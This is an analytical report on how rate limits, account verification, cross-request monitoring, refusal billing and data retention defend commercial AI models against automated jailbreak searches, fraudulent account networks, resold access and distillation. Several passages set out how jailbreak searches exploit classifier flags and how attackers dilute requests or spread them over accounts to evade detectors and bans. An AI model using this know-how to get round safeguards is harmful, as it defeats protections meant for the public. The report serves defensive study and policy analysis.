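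The search took about 660,000 requests and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 requests and $210 against OpenAI's. It produced universal jailbreaks in both cases. The researchers tested these on harmful biology questions that the search had not used, and scored the answers by how much of the required technical detail they contained. Before the attack, both systems scored zero. Afterwards, Claude averaged 25.5 per cent, or 68 per cent with extra prompting, and GPT-5 averaged 75.6 per cent. The Claude figures leave out empty answers.

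Best-of-N-style random search made no progress even against a much simpler classifier, which the new method beat in 25,000 to 30,000 requests. The formula 1/p is of little use for an attack like the new method, because p changes as the program learns. The time formula still applies if N is the measured number of requests.

Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000 requests a minute, so 660,000 requests take 165 minutes. The tier also caps input tokens for Fable 5 at 500,000 a minute, which can lengthen the search. If each request uses 500 input tokens (an assumption, since the researchers give only totals), the cap allows 1,000 requests a minute and the search takes 11 hours. On the same assumption, 800,000 requests would take 6 hours and 40 minutes on OpenAI's lowest paid tier for GPT-6 Astra. These figures apply today's limits to searches from 2025. The limits add little delay in these cases,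 but getting past newer safeguards may well take more tries.

| Tries needed | At 4,000 a minute | At 1,000 a minute | At 10 a minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| 660,000 | 2.75 hours | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 100 million | 17 days | 69 days | 19 years |

The monthly spending cap could matter more. The search's reported cost of $330 is below the Start tier's $500 cap, so the cap would not have stopped it. But that cost works out at only $1 per million tokens, since 660,000 requests of 500 tokens contain 330 million tokens. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic. At that price, the input alone would cost $3,300, and a customer limited to $500 a month would need about six months to finish the search. This assumes that the provider charges for blocked requests and that the attacker can't get a higher cap. The Scale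 tier's $200,000 cap would not slow the search.

To spread 660,000 requests over a year, a provider would have to limit the attacker's accounts to a combined total of about 1.25 requests a minute, or 1,800 a day. That is about 1/3,000 of the Start limit, and below the average rate of the AkiraBot spam tool. A programming agent that sent a request every five seconds would reach the daily limit in two and a half hours. A spending cap of $27.50 a month would also spread the reported $330 over a year, but such a cap would be workable for many hobbyists and few businesses.

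Ordinary commercial limits therefore make a search of hundreds of millions of tries slow enough to put off many attackers. A search of several hundred thousand tries still takes only a few hours, and the limits hardly slow one of ten thousand. The classifier and the model's training have to raise the number of tries an attacker needs from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions.

Developing Boundary Point Jailbreaking took longer than sending the requests it needed. Development took months, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the method even with help, according to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On an ordinary account, the many flagged requests would probably have led to a ban long before the search finished. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed measures against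 the attack.

### Anthropic's 400-turn test

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and ..." before anyone uses them at scale.

To test the safeguards, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 it had trained to help without refusing. The attacker tried to get another model to complete short offensive cybersecurity tasks. It had up to 400 turns per run and could go back or start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. This let it break a task into smaller pieces, as a real attacker might.

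The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 per cent of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57 per cent, both with their normal safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models like Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so that a failure would normally mean the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill.

Most of the tasks were simple, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. Many administrators do this legitimately, so there is less reason for a classifier to block it than to block a full attack. Anthropic argues that the remaining 5 per cent is therefore not a significant weakness, and says it had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks. This argument is plausible, but the test can't show how well Fable 5 would resist an attacker with thousands of times as many turns.

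Rate limits can explain almost none of Fable 5's improvement. At 4,000 requests a minute, 400 requests take six seconds. Even if each turn took ten requests, the whole run would fit into a minute. Fable 5 did better because its safeguards blocked more of the attempts.

A public contest gives similar evidence about human attackers. By 5 June 2026, participants had made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's. Anthropic estimates this took them around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, and only two that worked on a single task. But they had no API access, so they couldn't use heavily automated attacks. A program at the Start limit could send 100,000 requests in 25 minutes. Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed more than six times that many against the older classifiers.

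Two teams of specialists got further. AISI's testers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent roughly five days trying Boundary Point Jailbreaking, mostly on the Opus 4.8 version. It had some success with single questions but found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic later reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1.

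### When the number of requests hardly matters

An attacker can avoid the limit by searching for a working attack on a model that runs on their own hardware. Biroli, for example, tested up to 10,000 variations of each harmful request on open models. An attacker who did the same could then send only the finished attack to a commercial model, but it would have to work on that model too. At the time of publication, Davies and colleagues knew of no attack prepared on a substitute model that had produced a universal jailbreak against either of the classifiers they tested. Preparing offline is therefore a greater threat to weaker safeguards. Against the strongest ones, the attacker may still have to search on the provider's own service, where the limit applies.

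Some attacks work within a few attempts. As well as random combinations, Timm and colleagues tested 500 that an experienced specialist put together, knowing which techniques tend to work but not tailoring them to any one model. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok and Gemini, an attacker with a list like this would need one or two attempts on average, compared with 16 or 56 for random search.

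A jailbreak that took hundreds of thousands of requests to find can take very few to use. Davies and colleagues found that their attack worked on new questions even when the search had used only one question. If 1,000 people each used such a jailbreak for ten questions, the 660,000 requests in the original search would average 66 per question. None of those people would have to repeat the search, so each could stay far below any normal limit.

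Best-of-N successes are less dependable, since resending a successful prompt produced a harmful answer only about 20 per cent of the time. But at that rate an attacker needs five tries on average and has an 89 per cent chance of success within ten. A rate limit can delay the first discovery of a jailbreak, but once people start sharing it, the provider has to find and block it. Anthropic says it will update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 becomes public, but one that circulates privately could last much longer.

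## Can attackers get round limits by using many accounts?

A limit on each customer works only if it is hard for one customer to open many accounts. An attacker with k accounts can send k times as many requests as one account allows, and pays k times the cost of setting up one account. Getting ten times the limit therefore costs $1 if accounts cost ten cents each, and $500 if they cost $50 each.

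Computer scientists call this the Sybil problem, after John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper showed that, except under unrealistic assumptions, a network can't stop one participant from posing as many unless a central authority vouches for everyone's identity. A provider is such an authority for its own customers, but it knows only what it checks when they sign up.

Providers also close accounts they catch misusing a model. If an account sends an average of m requests before it is closed, N requests take N/m accounts. At a price of c per account, this adds cN/m to the price of the answers. The price of an account therefore matters most to attackers whose requests attract attention, since those whose requests look ordinary can keep an account much longer. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took about 660,000 requests against Anthropic's classifiers, which flagged many of them.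 If Anthropic had closed each account after 100 requests, the search would have needed 6,600 accounts. At $5 each, they would have cost $33,000, a hundred times the $330 cost of the search itself.

### The distillation campaigns against Claude

The largest known account networks have been used for distillation, whose requests look ordinary. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

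DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces training data for a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme and reword politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot targeted Claude's skill at coding, data analysis and using software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

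Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account for the whole campaign. An account in Claude's Start tier may now send 4,000 requests a minute, so it could send 670 in about ten seconds. Even spread over a single day, 670 exchanges is only about one every two minutes. Use varied widely between accounts. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of them, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each, which is still fewer than a Start tier account may now send in a minute.

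In a letter to two US senators on 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a later, larger campaign, with some 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) names Alibaba's Qwen lab as the accused. Over 45 days, this would average about 26 exchanges a day per account, or roughly one an hour.

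The campaign averaged 444 requests a minute, about a ninth of what one Start account may send today. The limits on tokens and spending are tighter. If each answer had 1,000 tokens and output cost $10 per million tokens, the answers would have cost $288,000. A Start account can spend $500 in a calendar month, and the campaign fell across three calendar months, so about 190 accounts would have been enough. The operators had more than a hundred times as many. They probably used most of them to keep each account inconspicuous and to replace those that Anthropic closed.

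A cap on each account would have had to be very low to interfere with the campaign. Under Microsoft's strictest cap on Bing Chat, 50 turns a day, 25,000 accounts could have made 1.25 million exchanges a day, about twice as many as the campaign used. To halve the campaign's exchanges, Anthropic would have had to limit every account to 13 a day.

Smaller distillation projects hardly need a second account. Google reported a 100,000-query attack on Gemini, according to Lawfare, and a Start account could send that many requests to Claude in 25 minutes. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used far fewer. Their 2024 paper describes selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps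 US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

### The US advisory and the Chinese replies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI extended the accusation to six companies, and said the targets included OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

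According to the advisory, the companies spread requests over providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and third-party services that strip out information about the sender. They also use a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that the advisory also lists pools of accounts. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which saves money because the price doesn't rise with use.

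The agencies want US companies to watch for such patterns, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. According to their advisory, the companies doing the distilling test the quality of the answers to detect this sort of countermeasure.

The Chinese government rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's AI development resulted from its own "technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said some US firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies,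 according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Alibaba had also not responded to a request for comment on the June accusation when the state-run *Global Times* published Chen and Zhang's (2026) *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

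Most of these replies defend distillation as a technique, which Anthropic and the US agencies also call legitimate in general. They give much less attention to the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, other firms' observations. But it has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

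The advisory's dates can't all be right. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had already released R1 that January. Later updates to V3 might explain some of the discrepancy.

Dates were also central to the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot had more than 15 days, but at most about six weeks.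 That is probably too little time to build a model around Fable's answers from the start, but it is enough to collect answers for a last stage of training, and MiniMax had shown how quickly a distiller can switch to a new model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for Kratsios's claim and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

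Sources also disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The US official also said that in talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

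Anthropic's own figures fit the more modest view at least as well. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies it first accused, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. But DeepSeek may have taken more from other providers, and the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value, since even 5,000 selected answers can be worth training on.

### Stolen keys and resold access

An attacker can also take over someone else's account. A stolen API key comes with the owner's payment details, history and limits, so the thief skips every check on new customers.

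Microsoft has accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of selling stolen access to AI services. It sued in a US federal court in December 2024, and two months later named four of the group's developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group used login details that customers had exposed in public sources to get into their accounts. It then altered what the services would do and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and buyers made the images. Buyers in such a market don't need to know how to steal login details or have their own account with the provider.

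By autumn 2026, resold access was also helping people break into computer systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which described its observations in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reported a "marked rise" in attacks using AI since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which it said attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The framework it was seeing most, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

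These frameworks run AI agents, which need many requests, so a rate limit should in principle slow them down. A reseller weakens the limit by spreading each buyer's requests across its accounts. It also spreads the loss from a banned account across all its buyers. The provider sees the reseller's accounts and may never learn who the buyers are.

### Raising the price of an account

A lower limit for new accounts, as in Anthropic's Evaluation tier, is the cheapest countermeasure for a provider. It hampers attackers who open a few accounts and immediately send as many requests as they can, as someone searching for a jailbreak might. It works especially well with bans, because an account that Anthropic closes in its first week never reaches the higher limits. It does little against 25,000 accounts that each send one request an hour, and a reseller can get around it by opening accounts early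 and letting them age. Among honest new customers, it most hurts a start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular in its first days.

Requiring payment in advance costs attackers less than the amount they pay, because they can spend the credit on the answers they wanted anyway. At OpenAI's minimum first purchase of $5, 25,000 accounts would require $125,000, but the attacker would lose only the credit left when the provider closed the accounts. Payment details are more useful as evidence. Anthropic used shared payment methods, among other signs, to link DeepSeek's accounts. Honest customers lose little by paying in advance unless they have no accepted card or only wanted to try the service for free.

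Phone verification makes accounts more expensive only as long as phone numbers are expensive. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked the black market in Google accounts for ten months. Sellers used free internet phone services to avoid paying for real numbers, and the price of a verified account fell by 30 to 40 per cent. Prices stayed down until Google penalised verifications from the phone companies that sellers abused most.

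Official documents are harder to obtain in bulk. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring API customers who wanted its most advanced models to provide a government identity document from a supported country. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under such a rule, a network of 25,000 accounts needs 25,000 documents. A reseller can still pay people to lend their documents, and a thief with a verified customer's key doesn't need one. Honest newcomers have to hand over personal information, and some have no document that the provider accepts. Providers can reserve these checks for their most capable models or for trusted access, a scheme that relaxes safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

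Anthropic's experience suggests that partial checks are not enough. By February 2026 it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. The Alibaba campaign began two months later, with slightly more accounts than the three earlier campaigns combined and 80 per cent more exchanges. The stricter checks may have made those accounts more expensive, but the campaign's operators still obtained them in large numbers.

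Regional blocks have a similar record. Anthropic withholds commercial access from China and from Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, yet all four campaigns got through. The block makes attackers pay a reseller, but it also moves their traffic into networks that mix it with other people's requests, which makes it harder for Anthropic to detect. Honest developers in China can't become Anthropic customers either, and some of the resellers' "unrelated customers" may well be among them.

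Another proposed defence is to make a user's computer solve a puzzle that takes computing time before it can read a model's answer, as Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues did in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022). In a typical puzzle of this kind, the computer looks for a number that makes a scrambling function produce a binary output starting with d zeros. This takes about 2^d guesses on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the provider can check the solution in a single step.

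Dziedzic and colleagues made the puzzle harder for queries that revealed more about the model, using a measure from privacy research. In their tests on image classifiers, copying a model took up to 100 times as much computation as before, while ordinary use took at most about twice as much. A puzzle of fixed difficulty on every request also helps against the Sybil problem, because the total work depends on the number of requests, not the number of accounts.

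Computational puzzles suit today's language models poorly because processor time is cheap compared with the models' answers. If a rented processor core costs four cents an hour, a puzzle has to run for 15 minutes to add one cent to the price of an answer, which is what 1,000 tokens cost at $10 per million. An attacker can run thousands of puzzles in parallel and wait, but a person with a question can't wait that long. Users would tolerate a puzzle more easily at sign-up, but an hour of computing would add only four cents to the price of an account. Making the puzzle harder only for distillers would require distinguishing their queries from other users' queries, and many distillers' queries look like ordinary work.

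Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton found much the same problem with email in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). Spammers could use hijacked computers to solve proof-of-work puzzles, so puzzles hard enough to deter them would also have stopped many legitimate senders.

### Moving to an open-weight model

An attacker who finds accounts too expensive can run an open-weight model instead. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. No provider counts the requests or closes accounts, and only the speed of the hardware limits the rate of use. Attackers who rent the hardware still need an account with a cloud company, but that company sees the rented machines rather than individual requests to the model.

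Attackers who use open-weight models give up some capability, but the gap is now small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

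For many attackers, a six-month-old model is good enough. AkiraBot needed only a line or two about each business, which open-weight models could already write in 2024. The NCSC lists cheap open models alongside illegal resellers, which suggests that people who break into computers also settle for models that are good enough, and Martin reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Limits and account checks have more effect on attackers who need something only the newest closed models can do, but those models keep that advantage for months rather than years.

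Distillers can't use an open-weight model instead, because they need the strongest model's answers. Some of them also publish the weights of the models they train. To the extent that Moonshot's models owe their strength to Claude, the accounts that Anthropic failed to stop have also helped attackers who don't need accounts, because they can run Moonshot's models themselves.

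## Can a provider spot an attack from the pattern of requests?

A fixed cap limits a jailbreak search and a busy shop equally if they send the same number of requests. To tell them apart, a provider can record each customer's requests and score them together. If the score gets too high, the provider can slow the account, charge for refused requests, switch the customer to a weaker model or close the account. Researchers call this defence stateful because how it handles a request depends on earlier ones.

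Near-duplicate requests are one warning sign, since a Best-of-N attack sends the same question repeatedly with small changes. Another is a burst of flags from the classifier. One flag may well be a false positive, but fifty in an hour are less likely to all be mistakes.

A provider can spot distillers when their requests are narrow and repetitive. Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt it saw, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultancy might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same skill. A provider can also look for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which suggested to Anthropic that somebody was dividing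 one workload among them.

Honest customers also produce some of these signs. A shop sorting customer reviews sends near-duplicate requests, because only the review changes each time. An AI agent that resends its history at every step also sends near-duplicates.

### Detectors for image classifiers

Much of the early research was on image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category such as "stop sign". Attackers sent these models large numbers of queries to copy them or to find adversarial examples, which are pictures that the model misclassifies because of changes a person would hardly notice.

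In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tried to detect attempts to copy a model. Their system measures how far each submitted picture is from the most similar earlier one in the same category. They expected an honest customer's distances to follow roughly a bell curve. An attacker who makes new pictures by changing old ones in fixed-size steps produces spikes at certain distances instead. Once it has about 100 distances, the system calculates a standard statistic that is close to 1 for a bell curve and raises an alarm if the result is too low.

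PRADA detected every earlier copying attack it was tested against, with no false positives. On a model that recognises digits, it caught one attack after 120 queries and another, which began with 5,000 random pictures, after 5,560. But it missed the paper's own new attack on a traffic-sign model when the threshold was set to avoid false alarms. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries, but also raised many false alarms in a simulation of a car sending successive photographs of the same sign as it drove closer. The shop with its reviews would have the same problem.

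Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker could evade PRADA by adding at least three to ten dummy queries for every real one, although they found it hard to construct suitable dummies. Spreading the queries over enough accounts would also evade it. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable for detecting several newer copying attacks. One queries the model with ordinary pictures from another collection, so the distances between queries look much like an honest customer's.

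*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a system for detecting searches for adversarial examples. The system stores a short numerical code for each picture a customer sends, produced by a neural network that gives similar codes to pictures that look alike. It compares each new picture with the 50 most similar stored ones and raises an alarm if, on average, they are too similar to it. The provider closes the account after each alarm, so an attacker needs one account for every alarm the attack triggers.

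One standard attack took an average of 14,720 queries to produce an adversarial example and set off 288 alarms, or about one every 51 queries. That is the highest rate possible for a system that needs 50 earlier pictures before it can raise an alarm. The researchers then designed attacks to evade their own system. The most effective one used a second neural network to make each picture look different without changing the classifier's answer, but it still set off 97 alarms.

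They set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures would raise an alarm, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. It surely would, because a customer who sent 10,000 ordinary pictures a day would set off about ten false alarms, and the provider would close the account each time.

*Blacklight* (2020) replaced the codes with fingerprints that are quick to compute and compare. It often caught an attack after a handful of queries, though the attack needed thousands to succeed. The researchers also imagined an attacker who learned as much as possible from every query. Blacklight detected 100 per cent of these attacks when they imitated one well-known method, and 81 per cent when they imitated another.

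*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argued that attackers who adapt to such detectors can still defeat them. An attacker can learn from each blocked query that it was too similar to an earlier one. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested waiting a random number of queries before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detector.

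*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives theoretical upper bounds on the detection rates of a broad class of these systems and shows how detection trades off against false positives. If a provider loosens its definition of "similar" to catch attackers whose queries are less alike, it will also flag more legitimate customers.

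### Why a jailbreak search sets off so many flags

A detector for a language model can use the classifier's flags as well as the similarity of requests. Flags are particularly useful against Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because the attack can't work without them.

The attack searches for text that stops the classifier from flagging a harmful question placed after it. At first every candidate text fails, so the results don't show whether a change has helped. The program therefore replaces most of the question's characters with random ones, which makes the question easier to get past the classifier, and restores them gradually as the texts improve. At each stage it looks for versions of the question that the classifier flags with some candidate texts and not with others, because only those versions show which text is better.

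An attacker could choose tests that the classifier is less likely to flag, but would learn less from each. A yes-or-no answer carries the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. If the classifier flags 10 per cent of the tests, each answer carries at most 0.47 bits. Compared with an ideal search in which half the tests are flagged, the attacker would need at least 2.1 times as many requests and would still collect about 43 per cent as many flags.

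This is why Davies and colleagues recommend "batch-level monitoring", which means looking for patterns across many requests. They argue that their method exploits fundamental properties of classifiers that learn from data, so a provider can't easily patch the weakness. AISI warns that improving the classifiers alone may not be enough. A better classifier should make the attacker's search longer, which also gives a monitor more requests in which to spot a pattern.

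Davies and colleagues did not measure how soon a monitor would have stopped them, because their accounts were exempt from bans. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced systems that monitor across requests, but the announcements don't include detection or false positive rates. The percentages from the image studies are a poor substitute because they come from small models and simulated customers.

### What bans add to the cost of a search

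The effect of bans on the attacker is easier to estimate. If the classifier flags a share f of the N requests in a search, the search produces Nf flags. If the provider closes an account after m flags, rather than after a fixed number of requests, the attacker needs Nf/m accounts to complete the search.

If half of the 660,000 requests in the search against Anthropic's classifiers were flagged, and each account were closed after 20 flags, an account would last 40 requests on average. The search would then need 16,500 accounts. At $5 each, they would cost $82,500, compared with $330 for the search without bans. At ten cents each, they would cost only $1,650.

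A lifetime limit of 20 flags would also catch large honest customers. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, a business that sends 10,000 a day reaches the limit in two days. A fairer rule would close an account after 20 flags within any 1,000 requests. The honest business would average one flag per 1,000 requests, while the attacker would still reach 20 after about 40 requests.

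But the attacker could then dilute the search with harmless requests, much as attackers could add dummy queries to evade PRADA. To stay under 20 flags, they would have to keep the real attempts below about 40 in every 1,000, so the search would take at least 16.5 million requests. At the original cost per request, this would cost $8,250, or less if the harmless requests are short. Without a limit on tokens or spending, one account sending 4,000 requests a minute could finish in about three days.

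By then that account would have collected about 330,000 flags, so a provider should also send accounts with very high totals to a human reviewer. A virology laboratory might need a different rule, because if the classifier flagged a tenth of its harmless requests, the laboratory would reach 20 flags after about 200 requests. Trusted access can prevent this if the laboratory has applied for it.

### Charging for refused requests

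According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company also bills for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything, in order to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It charges for refusals in three categories: biology, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to make Claude reproduce its internal reasoning. The last two are typical concerns with distillation.

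If refusals were free, an attacker would pay only for the attempts that got through. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, the input for 100,000 attempts of 500 tokens each costs $500. With free refusals, that would fall to $250 if the classifier stopped half the attempts and to $5 if it stopped 99 per cent, so a better classifier would be cheaper to keep testing. Charging for refusals removes this discount, but $500 won't deter a determined attacker.

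As of September 2026, Anthropic says it chose the three categories because it measured few false positives in them. It does not bill for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output, although these still count towards the customer's rate limits. Security professionals therefore don't pay for these refusals when the classifier makes a mistake, but people searching for a cybersecurity jailbreak don't pay for them either.

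The charge depends on the length of the request, so an honest customer can pay more than an attacker. A 500-token probe costs half a cent, but if an agent resends 200,000 tokens of uncached history and the classifier wrongly refuses the request, the customer pays $2 and gets no answer.

### Keeping requests for 30 days

A monitor can compare only the requests it has a record of. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. But some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep the text after processing the request. Automated systems can still check each request as it arrives, but they can't compare it with last week's.

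Anthropic withdrew this arrangement for its strongest models when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists Best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of attacks that become visible only across multiple requests.

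Anthropic said it would not use the data to train models or for anything else unrelated to safety. Its staff can't read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

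Many customers still objected. A bank or law firm holds other people's secrets and may have promised not to leave copies with anyone else, however careful the recipient. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. In its risk report, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic predicted that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

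OpenAI did not do the same. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), it agreed that some serious misuse is visible only across multiple requests, but proposed a different way to find it. Under its Private Safety Processing, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Software looks for patterns across related requests and reports only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. OpenAI can act on that report, but its staff can't read the text unless the customer chooses to share it.

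Anthropic announced a similar system within weeks. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argued that checking each request separately and then discarding it is not enough, because detection requires comparing data "across time and accounts". To address the privacy objection, the system lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still examines the data, but it sends any flags to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

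CX Today's headline overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day data retention was still the default for Fable 5.2 in late November 2026. Eligible customers could have zero data retention for their own internal applications, but only until they could move to the new system, which Anthropic was introducing in phases.

Sending flags to the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's key or an employee is misusing it, because the customer will want to know. It helps much less when the customer is the attacker. Anthropic can limit that risk by choosing who is eligible, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to everyone. OpenAI can go further if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. After written notice, it can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer on particular models and let its staff review the requests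 that its classifiers flag.

### Slow, mixed and divided attacks

An attacker can wait for old requests to drop out of the record. Chen and colleagues calculated that if a provider using their image detector stored each query for 100 hours, an attacker with one account would have to wait that long each time they were about to set off an alarm. With 97 alarms to avoid, the attacker would need more than a year to make a single adversarial example. Storing the codes for a customer who constantly sent the 1,800 queries a minute that Google's image service then allowed would have cost the provider about 14 cents a month.

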